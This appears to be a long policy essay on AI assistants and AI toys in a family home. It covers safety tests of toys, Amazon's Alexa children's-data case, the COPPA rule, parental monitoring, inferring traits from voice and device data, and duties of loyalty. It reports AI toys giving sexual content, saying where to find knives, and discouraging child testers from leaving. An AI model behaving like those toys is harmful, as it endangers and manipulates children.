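The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four AI toys in 2025, according to NewsNation's *Advocacy groups urge parents to avoid AI toys this holiday season*, and seven in 2026. Two of the seven gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, Daily Voice reported in *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). One, a $120 panda, listed ten places in a house to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on. The office tests described earlier found a similar decline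 in how well some models kept secrets.

When NBC News tested a plush cat sold for children as young as three, the toy described massacres in graphic detail and defined gang rape, according to Tangermann (2026) in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*. Walmart, Target and Macy's agreed to remove it from their online shops. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that at least 28 AI toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

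These results show that a toy can go on sale with safeguards that fail in long conversations, which some seven-year-olds have with their toys. They don't show that Alexa+ or Gemini for Home would give the same answers, or how often a child would hear such things in ordinary play, since the testers were adults looking for failures. *‘Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies’* (Klein, 2026) reports that in January 2026 Common Sense Media advised against AI toys for children under 5 and urged "extreme caution" between 6 and 13. By December, consumer advocates were urging American states to ban the toys, according to Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons Intensifies Demand* (2026).

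Two of the four toys in the 2025 tests also discouraged the testers at times from leaving when they said they had to go, according to a passage from the PIRG report quoted by FlowingData (2025). An adult can ignore this, but a young child may feel that she is abandoning a friend. A filter for sex and violence wouldn't catch such replies or sponsored recommendations, because both can be polite. Adults can at least try to allow for the seller's interest in a recommendation, but Leila may not know that there is a seller.

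### The US government's case against Amazon

On 31 May 2023 the US government sued Amazon over its handling of Alexa users' data, including children's recordings. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Relief* (2023), more than 800,000 children under 13 had their own Alexa profiles, which included their names, birth dates and genders. By default, Amazon kept their recordings and transcripts indefinitely, even if a child had stopped using the profile years earlier.

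The government also alleged that until mid-2019, when a parent deleted a child's recording, Amazon erased the audio but kept a written transcript and continued using it to improve its products. The transcript disappeared from the parent's screen along with the play button, so even a careful parent would have thought both the audio and the transcript were gone. For about a year, 30,000 employees had access to users' recordings, and roughly half of them had no business need for that access.

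Amazon said it kept children's recordings to respond to their requests, to let parents review them, and to improve Alexa's speech recognition. The government replied that responding takes a few seconds and that neither of the other purposes requires keeping a recording forever. In its second reason, Amazon used parental oversight as an argument for storing more data, but a parent can check last week's conversations without the vendor keeping them until the child is grown up.

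Amazon settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and a federal court entered the order in July 2023. The penalty was $25 million, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Amazon Agrees to Injunctive Relief and $25 Million Civil Penalty*. The complaint put Amazon's annual revenue at more than $380 billion, so the company took in that much roughly every 35 minutes. The other terms probably matter more to Amazon. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023), it must:

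- identify children's profiles that nobody has used for 18 months and delete the personal information in them within 90 days, unless a parent asks to keep it or the child starts using the profile again;
- delete a child's information when a parent asks;
- stop using deleted information to create or improve its products;
- describe its storage and deletion practices truthfully.

The order covers any comparable successor to Alexa, which presumably includes Alexa+. But it lets Amazon keep using models it built before deleting the data. The rule on inactive profiles also applies only to profiles Amazon knows are for children under 13. If Leila had no profile and used an Echo through her mother's account, that rule wouldn't cover her recordings, though Helen could still ask Amazon to delete them.

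### The children's privacy rule

The case was based partly on the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule (COPPA Rule). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explains that the rule applies to online services directed to children under 13, and to other services whose operators actually know they are collecting a child's personal information. Operators must tell parents what information they collect, get parents' consent and let parents delete the information. They may keep it only as long as is reasonably necessary.

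The Federal Trade Commission's *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025) made the first major changes to the rule since 2013. Companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply, according to Hunton's *FTC Publishes Final COPPA Rule Amendments* (2025).

A recording of a child's voice counts as personal information, so a service normally needs a parent's consent before collecting it. The amended COPPA rule has an exception for spoken requests. Morrison Foerster's *COPPA Rule Updates Are Here (for Now)* lists three conditions: the service must collect no other personal information, use the recording only to respond to the child's specific request, and delete it immediately afterwards.

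A toy that answered "What noise does a hippo make?" and kept nothing could meet these conditions, but an assistant that saved the recording in Helen's history or used it to train a model could not. Under the amended rule, a voiceprint is also personal information, so a vendor may need a parent's consent before it can recognise a child such as Leila by her voice to give her safer answers.

Parents must also consent separately before a company discloses a child's data for purposes that aren't integral to the service, such as advertising or AI training. Under this rule, Helen could let Leila use the speaker but stop the retailer from passing Leila's recordings to an AI developer. Because the rule concerns disclosure, it doesn't clearly let Helen refuse training that the retailer does itself.

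It is less certain how much of this protects Leila in the kitchen. A speaker designed for children is plainly directed to them, but an ordinary one is a general product, so protection depends on the vendor knowing that a child is using it. A child profile would provide that knowledge. If Leila's mother, Helen, never creates one, the retailer can argue that it didn't know, and Leila may lose protection.

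The rule is also about data, so it protects Leila mainly as a person on a recording. A toy could comply with it and still tell her how to light a match or pressure her to keep playing. Because the rule relies on parents to protect a child's privacy, it gives her no privacy from them. Adam, at 15, is too old for it to cover him.

### One assistant refuses and another answers

Suppose Helen has turned on the kitchen speaker's child settings, which block horror stories. When the speaker refuses to tell Leila one, she goes to the living room and asks Imran's display. It has no child settings, so it tells her a story about a haunted doll, and she doesn't sleep.

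Both devices followed their settings. Helen made a rule for one device and probably thought she had made it for the house. If the kitchen speaker refuses such requests 98% of the time, the display 90% and the tablet 60%, and their failures are independent, the chance that Leila gets her story from at least one of them is

1 − (0.98 × 0.90 × 0.60) = 47%

Making the kitchen speaker perfect would reduce this only to 46%, while raising the tablet to 90% would reduce it to 21%. These figures are invented, but they suggest that a parent who has carefully set up the device a child uses most should check the neglected one next.

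If the vendors shared Helen's settings with each other, an advertising company would learn that a seven-year-old lives in the house and what her parents don't want her to hear. Sharing only a signal that a young child may be speaking would reveal less. The display would still have to identify Leila's requests, and if it got this wrong, it might refuse to play Margaret's crime dramas.

Copying the strictest setting also isn't always right. If Leila asks where babies come from, the kitchen speaker may block the whole subject, while Imran would be happy for her to hear a short, true answer. If he left the display unrestricted for that reason, the settings differ because her parents disagree, and a vendor shouldn't settle that for them.

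A sensible default would depend on the possible harm. If a child seems to be asking about something that could injure her, every assistant should refuse to answer and tell her to ask an adult. Purchases should need an adult's code. For stories and awkward questions, a device in a shared room could give an answer suitable for a young child unless there was good evidence that an adult was asking. Adults would sometimes get answers meant for children, which is a real drawback. The low use of Alexa's parental controls suggests that many families would turn off anything much stricter.

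### What Adam's parents should be able to see

Adam asks the tablet how quickly someone needs to take emergency contraception. A few days later he asks what happens when a teenager reports an adult for hitting them. Imran holds the account and can read both questions.

There is a good case for letting him. Parents are responsible for their children's safety and often know things that an assistant doesn't. Adam may not be able to tell if the advice is bad, and nobody else can correct it without seeing it. In the JED Foundation survey, young people who used AI in distress also reported more past suicidal thoughts and attempts, so a parent who knew about such use might get help sooner. One parent in McReynolds and colleagues' study thought recordings could be useful if something was troubling her daughter, though she hoped her daughter would tell her directly.

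But if Adam knows that his father reads the history, he may not ask at all, leaving him with the same problem and less information. English law recognises this risk in medicine by allowing a doctor to give contraceptive advice to someone under 16 without telling the parents, if the patient understands it and certain other conditions are met. An assistant is much worse placed than a doctor to judge a child's maturity, but it is only giving information, and Adam could find the same facts in a library without his father seeing what he read. He may also be asking for a friend.

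His question about violence is a stronger reason for confidentiality. The adult might be a teacher, a neighbour or Imran himself, and the assistant can't tell which. A rule that alerts the account holder whenever a child seems to be in danger would work well if the danger came from a teacher but could be disastrous if it came from Imran.

None of the studies of toys and assistants above measured how often monitoring stops children from asking for help, or how often it leads a parent to step in. Any default therefore involves some guesswork. This one gives a child more privacy with age and less as the danger grows:

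| Age | Everyday question | Sensitive question without immediate danger | Immediate danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Parents can read the history | A simple answer, and parents can see that the subject came up | Send her to a nearby adult and alert a parent |
| 11 | Parents can see general subjects but not the words | A fuller answer and encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | Urge the child to get help and alert a parent |
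| 15 | Private | Private, with details of a clinic or helpline | Urge him to get help and alert an adult he has chosen |

If a child of any age suggests that someone at home is the danger, the assistant should give details of a helpline or the emergency services and not alert the account holder. It should also leave the exchange out of the history that the account holder can read.

Alerts to parents need a high threshold because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves immediate danger, and the assistant flags 90% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. In 100,000 conversations, it would send 90 justified alerts and 999 false ones, so only about one alert in 12 would be real. Parents would soon ignore the alerts, and many teenagers would have a private question reported needlessly.

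Vendors' settings don't generally follow a scheme like this. Alexa's parental controls, when Le and colleagues examined them, gave parents a dashboard for monitoring a child's activity, setting time limits and managing content. Without a child profile, a teenager's questions go into the same history as everyone else's, unless the assistant has a guest mode like Google Assistant's and the teenager remembers to use it.

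OpenAI took a middle course when it introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. Parents could link their account to their teenager's and set limits but couldn't read the conversations, although OpenAI could notify them if it detected signs of serious risk. This is closer to what a 15-year-old needs, but a notification could still go to a parent the teenager is afraid of.

It also depends on Adam having his own account. On the family tablet he uses Imran's, so before the assistant answers a question like either of these, it should at least warn him that the account holder can read the conversation.

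## What can be inferred from sound and device use

Besthe questions people ask, assistants and the devices around them collect ambient data, meaning sound, presence, device use and other signals that nobody deliberately provides. If Adam were warned only that his father can read his questions, he still wouldn't know what a vendor could infer from this data.

| Source | What it might reveal | Strength of the evidence |
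|---|---|---|
| What people say | Illness: Margaret asks what blood in her urine could mean | Strong if she is asking about herself. Vendors do turn some requests into advertising labels, but the known labels are about shopping and demographics |
| How they sound | A quarrel: Helen and Imran raise their voices | Good for acted emotions in a studio, weak for real kitchens |
| When they use devices | Absence: no lights, music or cooking for a week | Fairly strong, because an empty house leaves many signs |
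| What a model concludes from all three | Pregnancy: Helen orders vitamins, sounds tired and turns on the bathroom light at five every morning | Weak. The reasoning is plausible, but the closest tests used invented people |

### From requests to advertising labels

Outside researchers can't see how a vendor builds profiles on its servers, so they create test customers with known interests, have them talk to an assistant, and check what the vendor has inferred.

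In *Echoes of Privacy*, Khezresmaeilzadeh, Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested whether Google, Amazon and Apple label users based on what they ask Google Assistant, Alexa and Siri. Over 20 months they ran 1,171 experiments and asked 24,530 questions. They opened new accounts and gave each one a persona, such as a married person or someone interested in fashion. A computer then played questions that fit the persona, all recorded in one researcher's voice. To see the resulting labels, the researchers checked Google's advertising settings and asked Amazon and Apple for the data they held.

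When 200 new Google accounts were left unused for a week, Google labelled 195 of them "homeowner", 195 "not a parent" and 194 "moderately high income". Asking the assistant questions later corrected only some of these labels.

| Persona | Correct label after voice questions | Correct label after the same questions on the web |
|---|---|---|
| Renter | 80% | 100% |
| Married | 70% | 80% |
| Advanced degree | 50% | 60% |
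| Single | 30% | 60% |
| In a relationship | 10% | 60% |

These percentages come from about ten accounts per persona for voice and five for the web, so small differences mean little. The labels took 18 days on average to appear after voice questions and about two days after web searches. Asking about infants, toddlers or teenagers by voice never changed the label "not a parent". Imran's account could have that label too, even though Leila asks his display for stories every evening.

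Amazon's labels were more accurate but covered less. General questions to Alexa produced no labels, while commands such as adding a product to a shopping list produced the right one every time, after about eight days. On this evidence, Margaret's question about blood in her urine wouldn't give the account an advertising label, but asking Alexa to put incontinence pads on the shopping list might.

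The researchers found no labels from Siri, although Apple's privacy policy allows the company to infer interests for advertising. Linking the Siri device to a Google account didn't produce any Google labels. All these results cover only the labels that the companies disclosed, so there may have been more profiling than they show.

### What advertisers pay for

Labels matter commercially if they change what advertisers do. Iqbal, Bahrami and colleagues (2023), in *Tracking, Profiling, and Ad Targeting in the Alexa Echo Smart Speaker Ecosystem*, tested this with nine personas, including dating, religion, and health and fitness. Each had its own Echo and Amazon account. The experiment went as follows:

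1. For each persona, the researchers installed the 50 most-reviewed Alexa apps in its category and spoke the apps' sample commands to the Echo. A tenth Echo, the control, had no apps and received no commands.
2. A router they had built recorded which companies each Echo contacted. Encryption hid the contents of the messages.
3. Logged in to each persona's Amazon account, they visited websites that auction advertising space while a page loads. They recorded the bids, because advertisers tend to pay more for people they know something about.

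Installing the apps made no clear difference to the bids. After the researchers used the apps, six of the nine personas attracted significantly higher bids than the control. The median bid was four times the control's for the religious persona and about three times for the dating persona, so advertisers may have been responding to something more personal than taste in clothes.

The study's best-known figure, that bids were up to 30 times higher, compares the highest bid for the health and fitness persona with the control's average bid. Overall, the health and fitness persona's bids weren't significantly higher than the control's.

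Amazon's own guesses about the personas' interests were sometimes good and sometimes odd. Amazon gave the fashion persona an interest in fashion, but gave the health persona an interest in DIY and tools and, at one point, the smart home persona an interest in pet supplies. It returned no interests for the other six.

While the researchers browsed, 41 outside companies synced their cookies with Amazon. A cookie is a small identifying file in a browser, and syncing lets two companies recognise the same person. Those companies also synced with 247 others. Amazon didn't sync its cookies with any advertiser, and earlier datasets unrelated to smart speakers also show companies syncing their cookies with it. Syncing could therefore let companies match up their records, but it isn't evidence that they shared anything Alexa heard.

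Iqbal and colleagues also found that Amazon's syncing partners bid more than other companies on most of the personas. But the partners' average bid was also about three times as high as other companies' for the control, which had never spoken to Alexa. So the higher bids are weak evidence that Amazon told its partners about anyone's requests.

The control never used Alexa, so some of the gap could reflect the difference between active and inactive customers rather than anything about religion or dating. The commands were also scripted, and the researchers didn't answer Alexa's follow-up questions, so real conversations could reveal more.

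As of 2023, Amazon didn't directly use voice recordings to target advertisements, although it had patented the idea. It did use records of what people had asked Alexa to do, and updated its public pages to explain this after a draft of the study appeared. Amazon's position therefore allowed it to target advertisements using Margaret's requests, but not the sound of her voice.

Both studies predate Alexa+ and Gemini for Home, and there doesn't yet seem to be a comparable public audit of either. The old method may also miss profiling by the new assistants. Alexa+ can use a remark from last week in a suggestion without first labeling the customer as interested in "fashion". An auditor who requested the labels could find none and wrongly conclude that the assistant hadn't profiled anyone. A better test would have two customers say different things on Monday and then make the same request for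 a recommendation on Friday.

### Speech that nobody meant to share

Margaret at least chose to ask her question. A false activation can record something she was saying to somebody else.

To measure how often smart speakers activate when nobody has said the wake word, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020), in *When Speakers Are All Ears*, played seven of them 134 hours of dialogue from 12 television series, including *The Office* and *Narcos*. They played everything twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They detected activations by filming the speakers' lights, monitoring a router for audio leaving the building, and checking the recordings listed in Amazon's and Google's account histories. They used subtitles to exclude the times when a character had said the wake word.

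*When Speakers Are All Ears*, a study that played television series near smart speakers, found no evidence of constant recording. The highest rate of false activations was 0.95 an hour, for one Google speaker during *The West Wing*. Across all the series, the worst devices, including an Echo Dot set to answer to "Echo", averaged 0.40 an hour.

At that rate, the family's kitchen speaker would make about 36 false recordings a month if it were exposed to three hours of conversation a day. One in ten of that Echo Dot's false activations lasted at least eight seconds, so three or four of the 36 would be long enough to capture a sentence or two. A family may talk less steadily than television characters, which would lower the number.

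Some kinds of speech set devices off more than others. "I'm sorry" could activate Apple's speaker, as well as an Echo set to answer to "Amazon", and "I messed up" could activate one set to "Alexa". People say these things during quarrels. Unclear or foreign speech also seemed to cause more activations, and *Narcos*, with its Spanish dialogue, caused the most per word. If Dorota takes her calls in Polish, the speaker may record her more often than it records her employers.

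Most activations weren't repeatable. The same few seconds of audio would wake a speaker once and not the next time, so Dorota couldn't protect herself by learning which words to avoid. Dubois and colleagues also found that nearly all the activations sent audio to the cloud. Amazon and Google showed these activations accurately in the account history, while Apple and Microsoft gave users no way to see theirs.

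*Unacceptable, where is my privacy* (2020) used a pronouncing dictionary to find words that sound like wake words, had a computer speak them, and found accidental triggers for every smart speaker it tested. Vendors have had six years to improve since then, but their servers' second check for the wake word still happens after the audio has left the house, and Follow Up Mode doesn't wait for a wake word.

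### What a voice reveals

*HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 13 audio models (language models that accept sound) could guess facts about people from their voices. Most of the 22,000 clips came from public lectures by people whose details were on record. The researchers told the models to ignore the words and judge only the sound.

| Trait | Average accuracy of nine open models | Best of all 13 models |
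|---|---|---|
| Gender | 93% | 96% |
| Age group | 31% | 50% |
| Income | 26% | 61% |
| Education | 15% | 58% |
| Health | 43% | 50% |

Models can easily infer gender from sound, as human listeners can. The result for health is much weaker than it looks, because the clips were coughs, sighs and similar noises rather than speech, and no model was right more than half of the time. If the choice was between healthy and ill, random guessing would have done as well. The high scores for income and education each came from a single model and from people giving lectures, who may sound richer or better educated than they would in everyday speech at home.

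Few of the models refused the task. GPT-4o-Audio refused every question about weight and 94% of those about income, but only 20% of those about health. Wang and colleagues then gave six models a short instruction to avoid speculating about sensitive traits. Refusals rose from 28% to nearly 100% for income and from 15% to 44% for health, but stayed below 1% for gender. A vendor could therefore prevent some of these answers with little effort, but the recording would still contain the sounds, such as a cough, that a guess could be based on.

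In *The Man Behind the Sound*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) played AI models recordings of people who each had one of six diseases. The best model identified the right disease 49% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. The researchers had combined recordings from three collections, so the model could have gained some of this advantage by detecting differences between microphones.

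The same model recognised emotions with 91% accuracy, which is the best evidence that an assistant could detect a quarrel. But the recordings were of 24 actors performing eight emotions. At home, Helen may raise her voice because she is angry with Imran or because the extractor fan is on. The model also identified household activities from background noise, scoring 62% where guessing would score about 5%. So a false activation that caught no speech could still reveal what someone was doing.

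The models were much less reliable when prompted to explain their answers. One correctly classified an accent as Scottish, then labelled the same voice American when the researchers prompted it for reasons.

To get around this weakness, *The Man Behind the Sound* paired an audio model with a stronger text model. The text model suggests what to listen for, and the audio model makes a guess. The text model then generates simple questions about the evidence, which the audio model answers with true, false or uncertain. The text model can reject the guess once. Finally, it combines the results from several clips of the same person. This method beat the audio models alone by 10 to 41 percentage points.

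The method resembles what a vendor could do with months of recordings, but the people in the test weren't real. Eighty were composites the researchers made by assigning traits and matching sounds to a speaker. The other 40 were characters in television dramas, who give more hints than real people do because the writers want the audience to notice that somebody is rich or lonely. The models are also at least a generation old, so newer ones may well do better on both kinds of test.

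### What devices reveal without a microphone

Device use can reveal whether a home is empty, even if nobody speaks. If the lights, heating and living-room display follow their usual pattern until Friday and then stop, the family is probably on holiday. Any vendor that can control the thermostat sees part of this pattern, and Alexa's Hunches feature already relies on such signals. *Privacy across the boundary* (2026), a comparison of seven assistants, lists 20 kinds of user data, including device use, app use, location and voice recordings.

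Some of this information also passes between devices inside the house. *In the Room Where It Happens* (Girish, Hu and colleagues, 2023) studied how smart devices communicate over a shared home network. Devices exposed sensitive details to others on the network, and phone apps could collect those details and send them to outside companies. The details could serve as a household fingerprint, because a home's combination of devices can be distinctive enough to recognise it again.

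One of the researchers, David Choffnes, said in NYU's *New research reveals alarming privacy and security threats in Smart Homes* (2023) that nearly any company could therefore learn which devices a home contains, when people are in, and where the home is. He added that companies generally don't tell customers about this.

A list of the devices in a home can reveal private information. If a connected blood pressure monitor joins the network in March and a baby monitor in September, an app on Adam's phone might be able to detect both without any audio. Muting every microphone in the house would not prevent this. The research shows what companies could learn, but not how many of them use it.

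Timing is weaker evidence of why people do things. A bathroom light that comes on at five every morning could mean pregnancy, a bladder infection, a new job or a resident who can't sleep. The timing also doesn't identify which of the five residents turned the light on.

### Combining weak signals

Suppose a condition affects 1% of people, and the retailer has a signal that flags 90% of those who have it and 10% of those who don't, so its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Assume that the other two vendors have similar signals and that the three signals' errors are independent.

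| Among 10,000 people | Have the condition | Don't have it | Share of flagged people who have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 100 | 9,900 | |
| Flagged by the retailer | 90 | 990 | 8% |
| Flagged by two vendors | 81 | 99 | 45% |
| Flagged by all three | 73 | 10 | 88% |

As with the alerts to parents, rarity makes most of the retailer's alarms false. A second signal removes nine tenths of the false alarms but only one tenth of the true ones. The general rule is

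odds after the signal = odds before it × sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

The last part is 0.9 ÷ 0.1, so each signal multiplies the odds by nine. The odds rise from 1:99 to 9:99 after one signal and 81:99 after two, which is a probability of 45%. But requiring two signals misses 19 of the 100 people who have the condition, and requiring three misses 27.

Independence is a strong assumption in a shared home, because if Margaret has a cold, all three assistants hear the same cough. Suppose that half of the 990 people wrongly flagged by the retailer have a cold that leads the second vendor to flag them too, and that the second vendor wrongly flags the other half at the usual rate of one in ten. When both vendors flagged someone, they would then be right only 13% of the time. A vendor therefore learns less from three microphones in one house than it would from one microphone, a shopping history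 and a thermostat.

The starting odds matter just as much. If a house is empty on 30% of weekday afternoons, a signal of the same quality is right about 79% of the time when it indicates that nobody is in. Absence is therefore much easier to infer than a rare illness, even with equally good technology. People who know the family also start with better odds than a company does, so a signal that is nearly useless to an advertiser can be very informative to them. If Imran knows that he and Helen have been trying for a baby and puts the chance of pregnancy at 10%, a pregnancy signal of the same quality raises it to 50%.

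Someone has to combine the signals for any of this to happen. Rival vendors have little reason to give each other their best data, but a single assistant that reads email, orders the shopping and controls the heating doesn't need its rivals' data. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Hidden Profiles to Governable Personalization* that an assistant working across many services could infer traits its user never disclosed, and could combine sensitive information in ways that no single platform could before. Theirs is a position paper, so it offers no measurements to support this.

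They also see an advantage in the change. An old advertising profile is mostly numbers that a customer couldn't read, whereas an assistant could describe its profile of someone in plain language and let them correct it. That would be an improvement for someone with her own account, but in Helen's kitchen the assistant would have to work out whose profile it was describing and make sure that only that person heard it.

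### Harm from true and false inferences

A true inference can harm someone by reaching the wrong person. If Helen is pregnant and hasn't told anyone, her mother could find out by hearing the kitchen speaker suggest prams, even if the retailer hasn't disclosed any data. A burglar could use an accurate guess that the house is empty, and a violent former partner could use an accurate guess about when Helen is home alone.

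False inferences do a different kind of harm. Suppose Margaret asks the same question three times in a morning because the kettle keeps drowning out the answer, and the assistant suggests to Helen that her mother may be losing her memory. Helen might start checking her mother's bank statements or discouraging her from cooking. Margaret would find it hard to prove that nothing was wrong, and her annoyance could look like another symptom.

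A correct inference can also cause distress later, when circumstances have changed. If a model infers a pregnancy that then ends in miscarriage, the household may keep hearing about prams for weeks, particularly if labels take as long to change as they did in the Google experiments.

Better technology reduces only some of these harms. A more accurate model would make fewer mistakes about Margaret's memory, but it would reveal more real pregnancies. Letting people correct their profiles helps when a label is wrong, but not when it is true and the person didn't want the vendor to infer it. Correcting a false label may also require a person to reveal the true explanation. If the assistant wrongly concludes from Dorota's slurred speech that she drinks, she might have to tell her employers about the medicine that causes the slurring.

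### Inferences people would welcome

Margaret is alone in the kitchen when she falls and can't get up. She can't reach her phone, and nobody is due home for four hours. A speaker that recognised the sound of a fall could spare her a long wait on the floor, or possibly save her life. She may be glad to have a microphone that is always on for this purpose.

The assistant wouldn't have to be very accurate. Suppose Margaret has one serious fall a year, and the speaker detects 90% of such falls but also raises two false alarms a month when somebody drops a pan. Less than 4% of its alarms would be for real falls, which is worse than the retailer's signal for the rare illness. But the speaker could first ask Margaret if she is all right, and phone Helen only if nobody answered. If each false alarm took Margaret ten seconds, they would take about four minutes a year.

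If the speaker alerted Helen immediately instead of asking Margaret first, Helen would get about 24 false calls a year at work and might soon ignore them. So whether the inference is worth making depends heavily on who hears about it first and what they have to do. Asking Margaret first would also let her keep an embarrassing stumble private.

A speaker that misses one fall in ten could still leave Margaret worse off if she stopped wearing an alarm pendant because of it. Helen might also phone her mother less often. A vendor could use sounds collected for fall detection to estimate how frail Margaret is, without her agreement, and companies that sell to older people would be interested in that estimate. Before relying on such a speaker, the family would need to know how many real falls it misses and how often it raises false alarms in ordinary homes, which they couldn't learn from a demonstration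 with a stuntman on a studio floor.

Margaret could accept a service that listens only for falls, tells her first and discards everything else, provided she turned it on herself. Listening for a smoke alarm or breaking glass is even easier to justify, because those sounds reveal very little about anyone. Detecting illness from her voice is harder to justify. An early warning could help her, but there would also be many false alarms, and she can't dismiss a suspected disease by calling out that she is fine.

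### What the settings control

The family can limit some of this through the assistants' settings, though each setting covers only part of the problem.

| Setting | What it limits | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting recordings or choosing not to save them | What the account holder or vendor can replay later | Records of actions and product searches, and some transcripts for a time |
| Opting out of personalised advertising | Advertising labels and the advertisements based on them | Recordings, transcripts and records of device use |
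| Turning off the microphone | Everything people say near that device | Device use and network traffic |

The advertising controls worked in the tests by Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues. Opting out of Google's profiling cleared an account's labels, and they didn't return in the four weeks after the researchers opted back in. Google also let users correct individual labels. Opting out on Amazon replaced personalised advertisements with general ones, but customers couldn't remove individual wrong labels. Checking too soon could mislead a family, because new labels took one to three weeks to appear.

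Until March 2025, some Echo speakers could turn a request into text at home and send Amazon only the text. If Margaret asked about a cough medicine, Amazon would receive her question but not the sound of her cough. Since Amazon withdrew the feature, customers who ask it not to save their recordings have to trust it with audio it previously didn't receive.

Helen can opt out of the retailer's personalised advertising, but Imran has to opt out separately for the display, and neither choice affects what an app on Adam's phone learns from the network. Margaret can't easily find out what any vendor has concluded about her, because a request for the kitchen speaker's data would have to come from Helen's account, and the labels in the reply would describe Helen.

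## Remedies: loyalty duties, household-owned agents and local processing

Vendors designed all of the family's settings and can change them. Lawmakers could go further by requiring vendors to be loyal to the people they serve, or to open their systems to rivals. The family could also run its own agent or process its speech at home.

### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty is a legal obligation to put the interests of the person served above one's own. Doctors and lawyers owe this duty to their patients and clients, which makes them fiduciaries. *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (Balkin, 2015) argues that many online companies should count as "information fiduciaries" because they encourage people to trust them while keeping their operations secret. Margaret can't check how the kitchen speaker chose her washing powder, just as a patient can't check most of what a doctor does.

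In *The Fiduciary Model of Privacy* (2020), Balkin later added that these duties should also bind anyone who receives the data. If the retailer passed Margaret's details to another company, that company would owe her the same confidentiality, care and loyalty.

Loyalty can mean obeying someone or protecting them. A lawyer generally follows a client's wishes even when the client is making a mistake, while a trustee can refuse to spend a teenager's inheritance on a sports car. Richards and Hartzog (2022), in *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, mostly favour protection, because few people understand the technology they use or the terms they accept. They would limit the duty to what a person has exposed to the company. A dating app would have to look after its users' interests in dating, but not unrelated interests such as their dental health. A company couldn't escape the duty by getting customers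 to click "I agree".

Suppose two powders wash equally well. One costs $10 and earns the retailer $1, while the other costs $20 and earns it $5. Recommending the more expensive one would cost Margaret an extra $10 and earn the retailer an extra $4, which a loyal retailer couldn't justify. If both cost $10, it could recommend the more profitable one, because she would lose nothing. The model law in *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) works roughly this way, letting companies pursue their own interests until these conflict with the best interests of the people who trusted them.

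A loyalty duty would help where labels fail. In the e-book experiment, warnings and labels barely changed how many people chose a sponsored book. In *Designing Loyalty*, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) point out that disclosure is even less useful with AI agents, because a customer may never see the options the agent rejected. They would impose the duty on companies that develop or deploy consumer agents, particularly in areas such as health care and finance.

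Lina Khan and David Pozen, the best-known critics of the idea, questioned in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) whether a company could be loyal to its users when its directors already owe duties to shareholders. They argue that what is good for Facebook's users will often be bad for its shareholders. A company whose only paying customers are advertisers has little reason to put users first. Khan and Pozen also fear that a weak promise of loyalty could distract lawmakers from stronger measures against these companies' market power.

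Tuch, in *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries* (2021), answers the legal part of this objection. Directors must keep their company within the law, so if the law required loyalty to users, their duty to shareholders wouldn't excuse a breach. Asset managers already work under a similar arrangement. BlackRock was managing $8.68 trillion for its customers at the end of 2020, while its directors owed loyalty to its shareholders. Tuch accepts that a strict duty might cut off some of a technology company's income, but sees this as a possible benefit.

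Tuch's reply seems right about the law. It doesn't remove the vendor's motive, though, so a duty of loyalty would work only if someone could detect breaches. In the game described earlier, a vendor beside a neutral rival earned 6 by steering, 4 by staying neutral, and 0 if the household noticed and left. With a fine of *F*, a vendor that steers can expect

6 × (1 − *p*) − *p* × *F*

where *p* is the chance of discovery. If *p* is 20%, a fine of more than 4 makes steering unprofitable. If it is 5%, the fine has to exceed 34, or more than eight times what the vendor would earn honestly. Balkin would let regulators inspect companies' algorithms, which could raise the chance of discovery. Regulators could also test assistants from outside by changing which product pays the vendor most.

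So far the idea has influenced legislators more than the law. Marks writes in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* that the original proposal "never took hold in law". In June 2026 the US senator Mark Warner proposed the AI AGENT Act, which would create a register of trusted agent providers and forbid agents from benefiting themselves at the user's expense. The bill was still a discussion draft in August, according to Genasci Smith and colleagues.

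### Which resident is the vendor loyal to?

A lawyer who represents two people with opposed interests can usually withdraw from the case, but the kitchen speaker has to keep serving both Helen and Margaret.

Richards and Hartzog discuss a duty of impartiality as one solution for fiduciaries who serve several people. It requires the fiduciary to give due regard to each person's interests. This would stop the retailer from favouring Helen just because she pays, but it wouldn't settle whether the speaker should set the heating to 20 or 23°C. The model law doesn't settle this either. Richards and colleagues moved their principles for conflicts between groups of users out of its binding rules and into proposed legislative findings, which guide how courts read a law.

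The model law is also a poor fit for Helen reading Margaret's questions. Its test is whether a practice benefits the company out of proportion to the risk to people who trusted the company, and Helen's curiosity earns the retailer almost nothing. Margaret's lawyer could reply that even a tiny benefit is disproportionate if the account's design exposes her to harm, which the law defines to include damage to relationships. The retailer might then have to redesign its history page. Margaret would still have no claim against Helen, because the law exempts individuals acting for non-commercial reasons.

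Dorota's protection depends on which version lawmakers choose. The model law's duty of loyalty protects "trusting parties", meaning people who entrust a company with their data or their online experiences, and only they can sue over a breach. Dorota never chose to entrust the retailer with her call from the clinic. Balkin's 2020 version is much better for bystanders, because companies would owe duties to anyone whose data they collect in the course of business.

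### An agent that works for the household

The family could use a household-owned agent, an assistant that residents control and that deals with vendors' services for them, instead of making every vendor loyal. When Margaret wants washing powder, the agent could compare several shops by her criteria and give the chosen one only her address and payment. The shop wouldn't receive anything else she said in the kitchen. If all heating commands went through the same agent, it could also apply the family's minimum of 19°C and resolve the two assistants' conflicting thermostat commands.

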